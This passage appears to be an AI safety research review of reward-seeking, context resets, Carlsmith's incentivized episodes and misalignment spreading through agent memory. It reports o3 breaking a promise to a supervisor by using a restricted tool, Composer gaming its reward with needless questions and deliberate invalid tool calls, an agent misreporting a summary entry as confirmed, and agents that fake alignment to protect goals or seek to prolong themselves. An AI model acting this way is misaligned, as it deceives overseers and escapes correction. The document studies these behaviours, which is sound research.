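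Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how much models' behavior changed when their beliefs about their grader changed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one set, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other set reversed this. They then measured the difference in how often the two copies used a given style. An assumption that users and graders wanted the same thing could not explain the result, because both sets of documents described them as preferring opposite styles.

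The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The effect was large in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to complete the task.

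| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate check, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had an average gap of 33 points in favor of the grader. A version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points.

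These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on its beliefs about the grader. They do not establish the motive, since the measure cannot distinguish an agent that values reward for its own sake from a schemer that performs well for other reasons. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to identify what caused the different results.

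*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) addresses the wider question of why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind such changes. Such measurements could help researchers test qualitative arguments, such as the claim that varied training favors general motives.

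Neither study is known to isolate the effect of context resets. To do that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with resets and one without, and compare them. Højmark and colleagues' measure would suit such a comparison. So far, their findings are some evidence that some coding agents write notes for the sake of a score, but not that resets make this more or less likely.

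### Tests that would separate the motives

A researcher could change what the agent believes about the later context and see whether its notes change. Three changes would be especially informative:

1. No later context will come. The task ends when this context does.
2. A different model will continue the task from the notes.
3. The next context will have another job, such as writing documentation, and a grader will score it on that alone. The score for the current work is already final.

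| Motive | No later context | A different model continues | The next context has another job and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Usual notes | Usual notes | Usual notes |
| Finishing the task | No notes, more work on the task | Full notes on the task | Notes on the unfinished task |
| High score | No notes, more work on whatever the grader checks | Full notes if the other model's result counts | No notes, unless it treats the later score as its own |
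| Helping whoever comes next | No notes | Full notes, adapted to the new reader | Notes for the documentation work |
| Continuing its own activity | Attempts to prolong the task | Fewer notes, or attempts to keep the task | Notes that give it a further role |
| Continuing its own goals | Attempts to preserve its goals elsewhere | Notes that urge the reader to adopt its goals | The same |

The first test mainly identifies habits. The second separates concern for the agent's own continuation from the other motives, and the third separates concern for the task, for the score and for the reader. An agent with mixed motives would show intermediate results, so the size of each change matters more than whether there is one. If an agent writes useful notes in 80 percent of normal runs and 60 percent of altered ones, the difference would be twice its standard error with about 40 runs of each kind.

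The tests would work better with optional memory files than with requested summaries. An agent asked to summarise may comply whatever it believes about the future, and that compliance would look like a habit. Researchers should also judge the notes by how well a reader can use them, because length is a poor guide to effort.

A harder problem is that the agent may not believe what it is told. Højmark and colleagues kept the grader's preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. In one of their examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Their solution could also work here. Researchers could train one copy of an agent on documents describing a harness in which work always continues after a reset, and another on documents describing one in which it never does.

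Incidental changes in wording could also affect the notes. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studied unsanctioned behavior by varying 12 features of the environment, six strategic and six not, and estimating the effect of each. A study of notes could likewise vary a strategic feature, such as whether a later context will come, and a non-strategic one, such as the name of the notes file. If renaming the file changed the notes as much as removing the later context did, habit would be the best explanation.

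No published study is known to have run any of these three tests on an agent trained across context resets. The closest experiments changed the agent's notes. Luo and colleagues blanked or swapped CAMG-RL's files and found that later contexts relied on the notes, but the result would be the same whatever motive had led the agent to write them.

### What "the next assistant" reveals

Composer's summary of the Doom task listed work "for the next assistant". This wording is very weak evidence that the model regards later contexts as someone else, or that it was helping a successor and not itself.

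The phrase probably had no effect on the reward. A list headed "what I should do next" would have served the later context equally well, so training would not have systematically favoured either heading. The model's original style tends to persist in such cases. A person who leaves a note saying "whoever opens this file should check the backups first" may well expect to open the file themselves.

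Agents also use the opposite wording, describing an earlier context's work as their own. The agent in Woolford and Suzuki's experiment did this when it claimed to have "confirmed earlier" a false entry in its summary, but this too is the normal way to continue a conversation.

The content of Composer's summary is more informative than how it addresses its reader. Some of its warnings would be useful only to a reader with no memory of the work, so the model wrote as if the reader would not remember. A later context has no such memory, whether or not the model counts it as itself. To test whether the model treats its later self differently from another assistant, a researcher could ask for notes "for yourself" in half the runs and "for another assistant" in the rest, then give the notes to the same reader each time. A change in pronouns alone would mean little, but if the notes were less useful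 under one of the two instructions, that would be evidence that the model treats the two intended readers differently.

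## Whether concern for later contexts extends past the episode

A final reward shared across context resets gives an agent a reason to prepare for later contexts in the same task. After the task ends, the agent's notes may remain on disk, where other agents may read them. Whether the agent also prepares for those readers depends partly on how far training carries credit, and credit may not stop where developers would say the episode ends.

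### Two concepts of an episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might perform well in training as a way to gain power later, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the action's consequences, meaning that the consequences happen first and then affect the gradient. If training runs from January to July, no update can depend on what happens more than six months after an action, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long and may be much shorter.

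In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses once a day between taking a reward of 1 and giving the next day's agent a reward of 10. The developers call each day an episode. If training credits each choice only with that day's reward, the day is also the incentivized episode, and a policy gradient should teach the agent to take the 1. Krueger and colleagues found this result in a similar game.

Carlsmith raises a doubt about this, because an agent that receives a gift does far better than expected, which might reinforce the generous policy that produced the gift. A short calculation shows that a policy gradient would still favor taking. Suppose the agent gives half the time and cannot see whether it has received a gift. Its expected reward is 5.5. After a gift, giving has an advantage of +4.5 and taking has +5.5. Without a gift, the advantages are −5.5 and −4.5. The gift raises both by the same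 amount, so giving averages −0.5 and taking +0.5. If the developers also credited each choice with the next day's reward, giving would be worth 9 more than taking, and the agent would learn to give.

The intuitive episode can also be too short. Training a language model on text rewards computation at one token that helps predict tokens beyond the next one, so someone who treats each token's prediction as an episode could wrongly conclude that the model never learns to look further ahead.

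### Which later results can reinforce a note

For agents with context resets, the training rule determines the incentivized episode. The episode contains the results whose rewards count toward an action's advantage.

| Training arrangement | Unit that might look like an episode | Later results that can directly reinforce an early note |
|---|---|---|
| SUPO or CompactionRL | One context | The final result of the same attempt |
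| Each context scored on its own progress | The whole attempt | None |
| Linked attempts at one task | One attempt | The results of up to two further attempts |
| Hints carried through a sequence of tasks | One task | The results of all the remaining tasks in the sequence |

A paper's use of "episode" may not match Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on linked attempts, calling each attempt an episode and each group of up to three attempts a trial. By Carlsmith's definition, the whole trial is the incentivized episode.

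Under SUPO, the final reward covers every context in the attempt, even though each context looks like a natural unit because the agent starts it with a fresh window. A context is in this way like the single token in Carlsmith's example. Training therefore directly favors concern for later contexts in the same attempt, but not for the next training attempt, the next customer or the state of the project a year later. Any concern for those would have to come from the way the agent's training generalizes.

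### Why the concern might spread

Carlsmith points out that goals do not come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a math problem may learn the goal of getting it solved, and that goal does not expire after five minutes. Similarly, an agent whose goal is a working program may aim to keep it working after the grader has run, and so leave notes for whoever maintains it.

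Even if an agent learns a time limit, the limit may not match the episode. Carlsmith suggests that a model may measure time in tokens or simulated steps instead of hours. For example, an agent might learn that a task lasts about four contexts, which take an hour in training. If a user in deployment leaves for a week between the second and third contexts, the same limit covers more than a week.

An agent may also be unable to tell which context is the last. Suppose every task takes exactly three contexts, which look alike to the agent. As in the earlier example, writing careful notes lowers reward by 0.05 and adds 0.20 if another context follows. The net effect is +0.15 in each of the first two contexts and −0.05 in the third. An agent that always writes careful notes gains an average of about 0.083 per context, while one that recognizes the last context and skips them there gains 0.10. If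 working out whether another context will follow lowers reward by more than the difference, about 0.017 per context, then always writing the notes earns more reward.

This argument applies mainly to memory files. When a harness requests a summary, the agent can usually infer from the request that another context will follow. Some harnesses also let the agent count its contexts. Composer's harness tells the agent how many summaries it has written, so if the number of contexts had a fixed limit, the agent could learn to recognize the last one.

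Some trained agents keep up their habits beyond the lengths they trained on. SUPO's search agent benefited from many more summaries than it had in training, and the agent that kept expense records still used its notes on much longer ledgers. The benefits of training on linked attempts also carried over to new kinds of tasks. Jiang and colleagues report success rates of 81.0 and 50.2 percent on two types of household chores that the agents had not trained on, compared with 58.1 and 36.0 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. In each case, however, the benefit came within the same task or trial, and none of these tests gave the agent a chance to help a later episode.

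Carlsmith expects that training a model on long episodes, such as a month, would make goals that reach past the episode somewhat more likely. Such a model would have more practice reasoning about distant consequences and would know better what they are likely to be. If a long-term goal needs supporting habits, beliefs and patterns of attention, the model would already have more of them. Carlsmith also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about five minutes, but can't find a justification for it.

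*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, argues that running a business over a long period rewards an agent for acquiring money and influence. According to the essay, enough outcome-based training on such tasks is likely to produce a coherent agent with long-term goals, and most such agents would pretend to be aligned to protect those goals. The author put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 20 to 25 percent in early 2024, and wrote in late 2025 that developers had not yet done much of this training. A bug fix that takes six contexts is a long task for a language model, but it gives the model little opportunity to gain influence. Context resets matter to this argument mainly because they let developers train on much longer tasks, including some that do provide that opportunity.

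### Why it might stop at the episode

Training gives no direct reward for effects beyond the episode, and it penalizes an agent that gives up reward within the episode to produce them. In Carlsmith's example, a model with five minutes to solve a math problem instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. Even if the letter makes an eventual solution more likely, the model loses the reward for solving the problem now. The same argument applies to longer episodes. Even if an episode lasts a month, training cannot penalize a model for neglecting what happens over the next trillion years.

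How well this works depends on how much the concern lowers the agent's chance of success in the current episode. If spending effort on a later episode lowers that chance by 0.05, the difference reaches twice its standard error after about 1,600 episodes, as in the earlier example. If it lowers the chance by only 0.005, that takes about 160,000 episodes, so training may never remove the habit.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in separate evaluation runs at OpenAI sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help agents in other runs, often when they had little left to lose. In practice, this is concern for other episodes, though the episodes ran in parallel, and nobody has established whether training across resets contributed to it.

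A narrow habit may also be enough to earn the full reward. If the harness requests every summary, an agent can learn to answer that request well without any wider interest in the future. Simplicity also does not clearly support the intuition that training on long episodes encourages unlimited concern. Carlsmith considers this argument but doubts that "five minutes" is a meaningfully simpler limit than "a month".

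Developers can test for concern that extends past the episode and train against it. They could offer an agent a choice between finishing its own task and improving the notes for the next one, then penalize it for choosing the notes. Carlsmith thinks such tests are most useful before a model understands that it is in training. A model that already understands this and wants to keep a long-term goal could choose its own task to protect that goal from training, so developers could not tell from its choice whether it had such a goal.

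Carlsmith also considers whether training could give a model a long-term goal because the goal would improve the model's performance. Gradient descent works in small steps, and each step would have to raise the reward. A slightly longer horizon might not help if the model still has no way to benefit from the extra time. Carlsmith compares this to adjusting a few connections in the brain of a person who mainly wants to spend time with family to make them devoted to the distant future. Such a change seems unlikely, but Carlsmith does not rule it out, because gradient descent often finds paths that people fail to anticipate.

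Concern for later contexts therefore seems more likely to extend modestly past the episode than far past it. Leaving a clear note for whoever opens the project next takes few tokens, resembles the handoff notes in the text models learn from, and loses the agent almost no reward. Sacrificing a task for something that might happen next year loses much more reward, and training would correct it much sooner.

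### Composer's clarifying questions

Developers can move the boundary without meaning to. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a case from Cursor's training on real user interactions. The system collects users' responses to the current version of Composer, turns them into rewards and produces a new version in about five hours. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes to the user's code.

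Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not shift back toward editing when Composer asked too many. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

Jackson and colleagues do not publish the formula, but a simple version shows how the boundary could matter. Suppose an edit gets a reward of +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it. A risky edit that users keep 40 percent of the time averages −0.2, while a question gets 0, so asking is better even if the question is pointless. Now suppose training also credits the question with the reward for the edit that eventually follows. A useful question that raises the chance of keeping the edit to 70 percent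 then averages +0.4, and a pointless one averages −0.2, the same as editing immediately. The developers would still need a penalty for conversations in which the agent never makes the edit.

When scoring stops too early, an agent neglects work whose benefits come later, such as writing careful notes. An early cutoff can also let an agent avoid losses, as when Composer's questions kept a likely loss out of the scored part of the conversation. An agent scored separately on each context could similarly leave the hardest repair for the next one.

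Cursor's training of Composer had a similar gap. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so they could not earn a negative reward, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. SUPO's mask, which excludes episodes that run out of turns or summaries, could in principle create the same incentive, because an agent that is likely to fail can avoid the penalty by never answering.

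Cursor's boundary will probably move again as tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues write that users now usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect future agents to work in the background for several hours before the user judges a complete result. A reward based on that judgment could cover many contexts, so it would favor work whose benefits come too late for the current feedback to capture.

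### Memory that survives a training episode

Keeping an agent's memory files from one training episode to the next does not by itself extend the incentivized episode. Suppose writing notes lowers an agent's chance of success by 0.05 in the current episode and raises it by 0.20 in the next. If training credits the notes only with the result of the episode in which the agent wrote them, they count as a loss of 0.05. Success in the next episode reinforces using the notes. Over time, training could produce an agent that relies on its memory files but puts little effort into maintaining them.

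The writer's concern extends past the episode only when the writer also receives credit for the later result, as in the task sequences in *Connect the Dots*. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) does this with two models. One attempts tasks, while the other studies the attempts and writes instructions meant to help with future tasks that neither has seen. Reinforcement learning improved the instructions on most new types of tasks, and in some cases they also helped in substantially different environments. In *MAGE* (2026), an agent writes a diagnosis after each attempt and begins the next with all its earlier diagnoses in context.

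Extending the boundary makes training slower because linked attempts have to run in order, while separate attempts can run at the same time. Jiang and colleagues report about twice the training time for the same number of attempts. Giving more weight to later attempts did not always help. MineSweeper agents did best with a discount of about 0.9 per attempt, while Sokoban and WebShop agents did best at about 0.6.

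Credit can also go to the notes instead of the model that wrote them. *MemQ* (2026) learns a value for each entry in an agent's memory. If the agent used one entry to help write a second, and the second helps with a later task, both receive credit. The amount depends on how many steps separate the entry from the success, not on how much time has passed. A task that the agent attempts long after writing an entry can therefore increase that entry's influence, even if the model's weights never change. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) treats this as a wider research direction, in which rewards from many episodes determine which memories persist.

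Developers' comparisons of model versions can have a similar effect. Cursor gave different versions of Composer to different users and found that edits from the improved version stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often. If users' memory files persisted throughout such a test, a version that wrote better notes for later conversations could win even though no training update had credited it for those notes. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be much weaker than gradient descent in most cases.

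### Notes that persist in deployment

Most deployed models have fixed weights, so reward does not shape the notes they write. An agent that learned to prepare for later contexts may keep doing so in a harness where its memory lasts for months. Users often want this, since notes about a project save them from explaining it again. The notes can also carry an agent's tendencies into conversations where those tendencies are inappropriate.

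Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, measured a mild form of this. They gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, then set tasks where those traits were irrelevant. All eight models chose worse tool settings, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The 105 scenarios had been refined to produce the effect, so these rates probably overstate how often it happens in ordinary use.

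More serious goals can pass between agents in the same way. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary agents sometimes acted on harmful goals that earlier agents had written into memory. The researchers had prompted those earlier agents to be misaligned, so the result is evidence that memory can transmit harmful goals, but not that training produces them.

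Several writers argue that values could spread in this way without anyone planning it. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that a model with lasting memory accumulates beliefs and behaviors, so its alignment may change during use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists three ways this could happen: spread through shared memory, learning that generalizes in ways developers do not control, and an agent's own reflection on its goals.

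Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives the most detailed version. An agent might adopt a harmful goal only rarely, perhaps when it receives an unusually ambitious task, so tests before deployment could easily miss it. But an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to spread it to other agents, and shared files give it a way. The essay's real example is a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X, a trait that spread through public posts.

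Whether a message spreads depends on how many later agents read it and pass it on. Suppose an agent that reads a message copies it into another memory with probability 0.3, and two later agents read each copy. Each reading then leads to 0.6 further readings on average, and the message dies out after an average of about 2.5 readings in total. With four readers per copy, each reading leads to 1.2 more on average, and the message can keep spreading. A memory directory that serves a single project can preserve a bad entry for a long time but cannot spread it across a whole deployment.

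The objection that agents are not capable enough for this kind of spread has already weakened. Redwood Research judged such spread "still quite unlikely" for the models it discussed, because they were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning, but it expected that barrier to disappear soon. The newer agents that Wijk and colleagues studied coordinated for days.

Another objection is that long-term goals may lose out to short-term ones. If a system keeps the entries that help with the next task, an entry that helps now has an advantage over one that only matters in six months. Selecting for effects over six months would also allow only two rounds of selection a year. In addition, a written note has to influence a model whose weights already favor good behavior, whereas reinforcement learning can change the weights. If training has not produced a harmful long-term goal, a few sentences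 in a memory file may not produce one either.

Scale weakens these objections somewhat, because a company may run millions of conversations, which gives a rare event many chances to occur. Deployed agents also work on projects that continue after the conversation ends, so thinking about next month is more natural for them than for an agent in a training attempt whose files will soon be gone. Harmless habits and errors still seem much more likely to spread than ambitious goals, because they can spread without an agent planning it.

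### Design choices that move the boundary

| Design choice | Effect on the boundary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing memory between episodes | Prevents notes from affecting later episodes | No practice with lasting memory, and fewer chances to detect concern for later episodes |
| Varying the length of episodes | Keeps the boundary but makes it harder for the agent to predict | The agent may learn to prepare for contexts that never come |
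| Scoring contexts separately | Moves the boundary to the end of each context | The agent loses its incentive to write useful notes |

Erasing memory works only if it covers everything an agent can leave behind, including project files and storage shared between attempts. It also makes training differ from deployment, since many deployed agents have lasting memory. And it gives an agent that cares about later episodes no chance to act on that concern, so training neither penalizes nor rewards it. Developers could keep memory in a small share of episodes and use those to test whether agents give up reward in one episode to benefit later ones.

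Varying the length of episodes makes an agent less likely to fail when a real task runs longer than expected, but it also trains a general habit of taking careful notes that could carry over to lasting memory. Suppose every task takes four contexts and the agent can count them. Careful notes are worth +0.15 in each of the first three contexts and −0.05 in the last, so training teaches the agent to skip them in the last. If each context instead has a 75 percent chance of leading to another, whatever came before, careful notes are worth 0.75 × 0.20 − 0.05, or +0.10, in every context, and the agent has no reason to stop taking them. The harness could preserve the boundary by telling the agent when a context is the last, but it often can't know this in advance because the agent's own progress determines when the task ends.

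Scoring contexts separately removes the incentive for both useful investments in later contexts and unwanted ones, such as rigged tests. Farquhar and colleagues propose using an overseer's estimates, which would restore some of the useful investments. In their view, the agent's foresight then comes less from optimizing against later results and more from the overseer's judgment. The agent can still cheat within a single step, but they consider that easier to detect and correct than a plan spread over several.

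Carlsmith's discussion of short episodes points to a risk in rewarding short-term behavior because it seems likely to produce good long-term results. The agent may come to care about those results, even though its incentivized episode is short. A prediction is also less informative than the results themselves. An overseer might correctly predict that a plan will make a company successful in three years but miss the harm it would do to others. An agent that cares about avoiding that harm would then be hard to distinguish in training from one that does not.
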